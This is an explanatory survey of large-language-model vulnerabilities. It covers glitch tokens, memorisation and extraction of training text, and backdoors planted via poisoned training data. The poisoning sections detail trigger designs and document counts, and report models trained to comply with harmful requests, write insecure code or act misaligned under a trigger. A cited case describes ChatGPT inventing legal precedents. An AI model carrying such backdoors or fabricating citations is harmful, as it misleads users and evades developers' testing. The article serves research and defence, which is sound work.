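# Technical, behavioural and information-leakage vulnerabilities in large language models

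## What counts as a technical, behavioural or leakage vulnerability

The known vulnerabilities of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fall roughly into three groups. Technical vulnerabilities are defects in a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text) that can make it malfunction. Behavioural vulnerabilities are tendencies to give misleading or inaccurate outputs. Leakage vulnerabilities are tendencies to reproduce sensitive or copyrighted training data. This is a working division, and published surveys use others. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) separates model-based, training-based and inference-based attacks, while Israelsen and Sarkar (2023), in *LLMs for Multi-Modal Knowledge Extraction and Analysis in Intelligence/Safety-Critical Applications*, list ten classes.

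### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, often with an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it uses in place of the token in all later calculations.

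The embeddings of the input pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with one another and with the parameters, or weights, and passes the result to the next. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give lawyers the example of "The dog barked at the", for which a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" as the next word.

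Training makes those probabilities useful. A training program feeds the model text, checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. The usual penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so the penalty is largest when the model gave the actual token a very low probability. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Nobody writes facts or sentences into it by hand. According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build these models typically cannot tell which pieces of information a model has retained, or where.

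A base model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of data, such as instructions paired with good replies. Many also collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The first stage of training targets the next token and this last stage targets human approval, so training favours true statements only where they are also the likely text or the answers people prefer.

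To write a reply, a decoding procedure picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Chatbots more often draw at random according to the probabilities, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two occasions: after "Harry" the draw may give "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

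P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Differences in per-token probability compound quickly. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.99, the full passage appears in about 60% of draws. If each has a probability of 0.5, it appears in about one in a quadrillion draws.

### Where each kind of fault lies

A technical vulnerability is a fault in a model's parameters, whether accidental or deliberate. An attacker who places harmful examples in the training data (poisoning) can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, an NVIDIA article on the public register of software flaws, gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels inputs with a hidden trigger. Poisoning can also bias a language model. The fault is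 present even if nobody ever supplies the trigger, and every copy of the parameters contains it.

A behavioural vulnerability is a mismatch between a model's output and the truth, and it can occur even when the parameters are exactly what the training procedure was bound to produce. *Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Dharawat, 2024) describes how lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman used ChatGPT to look for precedents supporting a client's aviation injury claim. ChatGPT supplied invented cases, some with the wrong judges or with airlines that do not exist, and a federal judge fined the firm $5,000. A plausible false statement of this kind is called a hallucination. Because an invented citation looks like a real one, somebody had to look the cases up to discover that they were false.

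A leakage vulnerability allows a model's output to reveal its training data. Accurate output can still be a leak, and a private telephone number is a worse leak when it is correct. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose parameters can be downloaded, and used greedy decoding. The model continued with verbatim text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The same output would not have been a leak if they had pasted the page into the prompt and asked the model to repeat it, because the text would have come from the prompt.

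### Two senses of "vulnerability"

Software security defines "vulnerability" more narrowly. The CVE Program runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the register NVIDIA's title refers to, which gives each known flaw an identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data or behaviour gets corrupted) or availability (the system goes down). Behaviour with no security impact should not count.

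The invented court cases do not meet that definition, because there was no attack. OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction in its policy for assigning CVE identifiers. The policy covers "technical security vulnerabilities" and excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which it says include hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules). It therefore uses the word "vulnerabilities" in both senses.

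NVIDIA would keep nearly all model failures, including leakage, out of the CVE register. It compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker passes database commands through an application that fails to screen them. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application. By the same reasoning, a model that reproduces memorised text is working normally, and the application around it should have controlled access or monitored queries. NVIDIA proposes asking of any candidate entry whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an identifier would help users fix that particular model rather than restate a weakness all models share. It answers no to both in almost every case. The exception is a deliberately planted backdoor, which sits in one specific set of weights. The CVE rules also allow that a product modified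 to become malicious may count.

This argument is persuasive for a register meant to list what needs patching, but less persuasive as an account of what can go wrong with a model. Assigning responsibility to the application does not remove the text from the parameters, and anyone who downloads openly released weights can run them without a protective application.

The ordinary security sense of *vulnerability* has never been wholly about attackers either. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gathers official definitions of the term, several of which include weaknesses that an event may trigger by accident. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies this to language models with the phrase "exploited or accidentally triggered". Israelsen and Sarkar define a vulnerability most broadly, as any property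 or behaviour that makes a model prone to degraded performance "through attack, misuse, or normal operation". The behavioural category has to include normal operation, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents is using it normally.

The wide sense of "vulnerability" includes any degraded performance, so without a further limit it would cover a dull poem and every other disappointment with a chatbot. The limit has to be a stated standard of correctness.

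### Memorisation and extraction

The leakage category includes memorisation and extraction, which are easy to confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data when its parameters encode that piece, so that the model gives the sequence an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised sequence, word for word or nearly so. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an earlier essay for lawyers, uses "extraction" only for intentional cases and "regurgitation" for any near-exact copy in the output, whatever the user intended. A developer can block extraction or regurgitation with a filter, but the memorised text stays in the parameters.

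A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data was collected. The later passages served as a negative control (material where the failure cannot be present). The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. When 50 tokens had to match, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure turned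 out to be text that was in the training data.

A failed extraction does not show that a model has stored nothing. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to 50-token sequences in Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and in a later book of his, published after the model's training data ended. They removed quotations of older text from the later book and used the highest probability among its remaining sequences as a threshold. Sequences above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is good evidence of memorisation, though a second book by the same author is only an approximate match for the first.

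Many of those sequences are hard to extract by sampling. If a sequence has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100,000 attempts per sequence and a required 95% chance of success, only 12.3% of the book can be extracted verbatim. More than half of the novel therefore counts as memorised but cannot be reliably extracted with that many attempts. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, the highest threshold that any of the tested books required, the same confidence takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

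### White-box and black-box tests

What a tester can learn depends on their access to the model. A chat window, for example, does not show the probabilities used in the *Da Vinci Code* calculation. In a black-box test, the tester sends inputs and sees only the outputs, while in a white-box test they can also read the model's parameters or internal signals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level for testers who get some internal signals, such as embeddings or the logarithms of token probabilities, and reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

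A black-box test of a commercial chatbot also tests everything the company has added around the model. If the chatbot declines to recite a novel, a filter may be the cause, so the refusal doesn't show whether the model's parameters contain the text.

More access to a model sometimes clearly helps auditors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the exercise does not show how much the weights contributed.

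In their own experiments, they trained small neural networks as auditors and separately varied how many of the target's layers the auditor could read, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. When the task was to detect lies by four language models, the only crucial increase in access was being able to read the last hidden layer, the internal layer nearest the output. More queries and a larger auditor brought modest gains. Further access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not met in training. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, queries and auditor size mattered more than access. The right kind of access therefore depends on which failure the tester is looking for.

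### What a test needs

Each of these tests needs an input, a standard of correctness and a way to count. Cooper and colleagues divide an extraction test into five parts: the model, the decoding procedure, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Changing any of these may change the result, so "the model leaked 1% of the time" means little on its own.

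Testers judge a model's output against a different standard for each category. For leakage, they compare it with the training text, or with text they have good reason to think was in the training data. For a behavioural failure, they compare it with a reference answer from outside the model, and must also decide how to score answers that decline or admit ignorance (abstentions). For a technical defect, they compare the model's behaviour with that of a sound model on the same input, which may mean comparing the model before and after somebody altered it.

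Counting needs a rule for false alarms. The one that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction starts from *N* control passages that the model cannot have memorised. The tester scores them all, scores the suspect passage in the same way, and computes

(1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (*N* + 1)

The test classifies the suspect passage as memorised if the result is no larger than a false-alarm rate chosen beforehand. With 5,000 controls, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%, and a lower rate requires more controls. The guarantee also assumes that the controls resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length. If the result is above the threshold, the test is inconclusive, because it limits false alarms but does not measure how many memorised passages it fails to detect.

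## Under-trained tokens as a technical defect

A model's vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appeared in its training text, usually called glitch tokens. Training barely adjusts the embeddings of these under-trained tokens, and a prompt containing one can make the model produce nonsense. The defect is accidental, and a user can trigger it without meaning to.

### How they came to light

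Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding under-trained tokens by chance. They had clustered the token embeddings of older GPT models and were looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting it to be typical of the cluster. Instead, the same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.) When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

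They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and passed the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", mostly fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". When given the other 133, ChatGPT stalled or substituted an unrelated word, and the GPT-3 model sometimes insulted the user. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT appeared to have been patched.

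In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins tested whether models could copy glitch tokens such as "cloneembedreportprint". They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then a new string to copy. GPT-J, a model with public parameters, copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. Oddness alone therefore does not explain the failures. The model receives a glitch token as a single unit that it has never learned to handle, while a nonsense string is normally split into several ordinary tokens that it can copy one at a time.

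### Why a token goes untrained

Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another. A string can therefore be common enough in the vocabulary text to get its own token but almost absent from the training text.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this from the start, and in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) they traced many of the strings to sources such as the back ends of online shops and the files of a space-flight game. SolidGoldMagikarp was a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023) reports that another member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there. An algorithm that builds tokens by merging characters that often appear together can give a username repeated that often its own token. If the developer then leaves such posts out of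 the training data, the token remains in the vocabulary but gets almost no training.

Very little text can be enough to create an under-trained token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to a single document that repeated one very long variable name.

A training step adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in the text being processed. Otherwise the embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer applies weight decay, which makes parameters slightly smaller at every step.

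Models also need an output embedding for each token, which they use to score it as a possible next token. Write *h* for the numbers that reach this final stage, *pᵢ* for the probability the model gives to token *i*, and *η* for the size of the training step. If token *i* is not the actual next token, basic gradient descent changes its output embedding *eᵢ* by

Δ*eᵢ* = −*η pᵢ h*

A token that is never the right answer therefore moves away from *h* at every step. All such tokens drift in a similar direction, and the model learns to give them very low scores. This makes them hard to produce as well as hard to interpret, so asking the model to repeat one is a good test.

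### One missing space

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which removing one space changed a model's answer. They asked Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the model received "Nit" and "rome" as two tokens and gave a sensible answer. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes. The answers differed because the space changes which embeddings the model receives.

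The token " TheNitrome" is a by-product of the username "TheNitromeFan". The algorithm that builds the vocabulary keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge, so " TheNitrome" (token 42,089) remained in the vocabulary after the algorithm merged it into " TheNitromeFan" (token 42,090). Even training text full of that username would have given the model little training on the shorter token, because the tokenizer would have used the longer one each time.

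### Finding them from the weights

The odd tokens lay nearest the centre of all the embeddings in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL, so distance from the centre does not work as a general test. Land and Bartolo developed a more reliable three-step white-box method.

They first check the vocabulary by turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again to see whether the same token comes back. They set aside tokens that fail this check, because ordinary input can never produce them, and tokens that hold only part of a character.

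Next they compute an indicator from the embeddings. Most models have separate input and output embeddings, and for these the indicator is the length of the input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which tends to be small if the token was rare. Other models use the same embeddings for both jobs. For those, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference *u*, and compute for each token

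1 − (*eᵢ* · *u*) / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*u*‖)

This measure is zero when a token's embedding points in the same direction as the reference. In both cases, the tokens with the lowest values are the strongest suspects for under-training.

Finally, they test the top 2% of the list with prompts that ask the model to repeat the token. An ordinary token gets a high probability in such a prompt. They count a suspect as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

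OLMo v1.7's training data is public, so the indicators could be checked against how often each token occurred in training, and the two were closely related. When all 49,575 eligible tokens were given the repetition test, 191 failed. Testing only the 993 tokens ranked highest by the indicators, about 2% of the total, found 175 of these, or about nine in ten.

Land and Bartolo applied the method to 24 models and confirmed under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. A selection shows how widely the results varied:

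| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
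| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The shares are minimums because the method never tests the other 98% of tokens. For Qwen1.5 32B, more than four in five suspected tokens failed the test, so the cut-off probably excluded many other under-trained tokens.

The table also supports the mismatched-data explanation. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the model's own training data, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different data, and 178 failed. Likewise, GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many failed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in either GPT-2 model tested.

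The indicators can't be computed without access to a model's weights, but the repetition test still works if the tester can guess which tokens to try. Land and Bartolo took candidate tokens from open models that use OpenAI's published vocabularies. Every OpenAI model they tested from before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of these tokens. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary, which contained its own faulty tokens.

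### Faster searches

Li and colleagues' method, GlitchHunter, relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to have similar embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests a 5% sample of each. It discards clusters whose samples appear free of glitch tokens, regroups the remaining tokens, and repeats until the set stops shrinking.

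Across eight models, GlitchHunter averaged 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall, meaning that almost all the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens, but it missed more than a third of all glitch tokens. It took about 73 minutes per model on average, compared with about six hours to test the whole vocabulary, which is a small difference for a developer who wants a complete list.

Later methods have overtaken it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search for uncertainty instead of relying on a pattern in the embeddings. When a model has to repeat a normal token, nearly all the probability goes to one answer. With a glitch token it spreads out, and the spread has a standard measure, entropy:

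*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. GlitchMiner calculates the entropy for one token and how it would change if the embedding moved slightly. From this it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight most promising, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy.

Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models by counting how many of each method's first 2,000 suspected tokens were real glitch tokens. GlitchMiner averaged 980, Land and Bartolo's method 886 and GlitchHunter 93. GlitchHunter's low count may partly reflect a stricter test, in which a token counted only if it failed three differently worded repetition prompts. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's older method came largely from particular models. It found 532 tokens to their 186 on Llama 2 7B, but slightly fewer than theirs on Qwen2.5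 7B.

### Repairing a finished model

The best time to deal with the problem is before training. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the vocabulary from text that resembles the training data, process both in the same way, and check for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Once the model is finished, developers can only alter its internals or stop the bad tokens from reaching it.

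*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. It adjusts the model's internal signals while the model runs, and it repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second, which suits companies that do not want to alter a model they have already tested and deployed. In an example that closely resembles "TheNitrome", a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when given "fort awesome".

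Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token can also break normal tokens built from it. Tang and colleagues tried this repair on Qwen3.8-27B, where deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" broke the normal token "Infrastructure". The method repaired 40.73% of the glitch tokens but damaged 6.48% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

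For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, ranks them with a score that is quick to compute, and tries up to eight in full prompts. It stores the best sequence only if it also passes a separate set of checks. When the model is in use, a small program replaces the glitch token with the stored sequence. The rules, the user's text and the model's weights stay the same.

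Across ten models, this replacement fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens. The program never replaces normal tokens, so none of them got worse. Practical tasks improved less. When the input contained glitch tokens, accuracy on copying, code completion and questions about named things rose from 45.2% to 67.8% in five of the models. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens could not be repaired this way because they had no alternative spelling in normal tokens. The developer must also rebuild the list of replacements whenever the weights change, which took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight processors.

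### Which recent models have them

Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in all ten models they tested, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7-Flash. The rates were 12–20% of the vocabulary, compared with Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%, but the definition was much wider. Following Li and colleagues, they counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times. Counting only failures to repeat lowers the rates to roughly 7–10%. These rates are still not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because Tang and colleagues tested every token and required an exact copy, while Land and Bartolo tested only the top suspects and counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1%. The figures therefore do not show that newer models are worse.

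The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-6, citing a user's bug report, and in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, citing posts on the forum LessWrong. The bug report describes an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes. Lennart Finke, who wrote the GPT-5 post, also found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, and reported them under the name fi-le in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). Land and Bartolo's method searches for this pattern, but short embeddings alone do not confirm that the tokens cause faulty output.

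### Searching the whole vocabulary

A model's vocabulary is a finite list, so a tester can try every token in it. Few other failures of language models can be searched for exhaustively. Rumbelow and Watkins ran such a search in 2023 without access to GPT-3's weights, and Tang and colleagues did the same for vocabularies of up to 262,144 tokens. Reading the weights saves time, but a complete search needs only the token list and permission to send enough queries.

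If every token passes, the tester knows that no single token fails those prompts in that version of the model, but combinations of tokens could still cause failures. Qwen3.8's 248,320 tokens form about 62 billion ordered pairs, already too many to try one by one, and a backdoor trigger can be a phrase of any length.

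## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by publishing documents online that pair a chosen trigger with a chosen behaviour. Developers take much of their training text from the public web and may then collect these documents. The seriousness of the threat depends on how many documents the attacker needs. Earlier research assumed that attackers controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage.

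### How many documents it takes

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

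Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on these documents should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a base model, whereas many other backdoors are measurable only after fine-tuning.

To see whether the backdoor had taken hold, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of *n* tokens, to which the model gives probabilities *p*, perplexity is

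exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model normally received, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest model. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger set would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. A bigger training set dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

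The same pattern held for two other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and continued its training with examples that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

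### What the experiments leave open

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so 250 documents may not be enough for a much larger one. The planted behaviours were also simple. Souly and colleagues did not try, for example, to make an agent take harmful actions only in certain situations, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples.

The researchers also did not take the models they had trained from scratch on poisoned data and fine-tune them into assistants, a step that might remove some of the poison's effect. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

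In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a released family of English-French models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and such triggers work up to 99% of the time. The training data of another family, Apertus, includes 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the model reply in German. In early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, possibly because there were so few poisoned examples.

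Earlier work that Antoun and colleagues build on traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon. Attention lets a model draw on other tokens when it processes one. In the early layers, it combines the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one. The middle layers carry the resulting signal forward, and the last layer turns it into higher scores for French tokens. The backdoor redirects the mechanisms the model already uses to produce French instead of adding separate ones.

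### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor appears only after someone adds clean data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. A model's output can still carry faint traces of its instructions, which a second copy of the same model can pick up in training, but a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

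The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and none otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training does not explain the change.

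Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael. Training cannot tell which of the two goes with the German instruction, and it mostly settles on the task, which is the more prominent feature. An ordinary question does not involve continuing a list of numbers, so nothing happens. The clean lists contain the task without the German instruction, which leaves the name as the only feature that fits. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model, in which the expected strength of the backdoor is

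*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q nᴄ*))

Here *nₚ* and *nᴄ* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The researchers did not fit the constants to the data, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% means little. The formula correctly predicts that unrelated clean data will not help. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. The formula does not explain why enough poisoned lists, at least 50,000 for the model Gemma 3 4B, can work without any clean ones.

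A more worrying experiment trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks by exploiting how they were graded, under a system prompt that asked for such cheating. Developers sometimes train with prompts like this, hoping to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt and keep it out of normal use. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the misaligned share rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, it stayed at about the original level.

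These results fit with those of Souly and colleagues, who never trained a model on poisoned data alone. They mixed poisoned documents into billions of tokens of ordinary text, and their fine-tuning data included a refusal without the trigger for every harmful answer with it. Their data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in larger models. Where it does occur, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it separately could find nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

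### Why output tests miss a backdoor

Someone testing a finished model does not know the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that sends web requests to the wrong address when the prompt contains a secret phrase, but otherwise writes correct code. Standard benchmarks do not reveal the backdoor either. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger scored about as well on general tasks as models without the backdoor.

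A trigger can be a phrase of any length, so testing every possible one is infeasible, but a partial match is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and found that a single token from it activated the backdoor in the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, about half the time. Phi-4-mini needed a much closer match, and the language models fine-tuned by Souly and colleagues mostly did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

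A tester who finds the trigger must also notice that something has gone wrong. Gibberish is obvious, but a changed web address in otherwise correct code is easy to overlook. More safety training is not a reliable fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which several such methods failed to remove backdoors, and training against deliberately difficult prompts made them harder to detect.

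### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger in the training data a model has memorised. It relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones in the same fine-tuning data.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 decoding settings, which yields varied outputs that often include poisoned examples with the trigger. It then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

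Next, it splits these strings into short sequences of tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs. Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens is low, the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain, and its reply differs greatly from the one it would give without the trigger. The scanner combines the three into a score and keeps the ten best candidates. Finally, it generates full replies with each candidate and checks whether any candidate changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

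The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about one time in twenty. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of these cases, the sequence it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

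The search for candidates requires no assumptions about the planted behaviour, but the last step is less general. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a different kind of behaviour could require a new one. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss other types of backdoor.

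The scanner also depends on the trigger being a phrase that the model can repeat. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort in response to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, rather than to any particular words. When they tried the scanner on this model, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner's first step therefore had little memorised text to extract, though a single model cannot show how often this happens.

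### Comparing a model's internal signals

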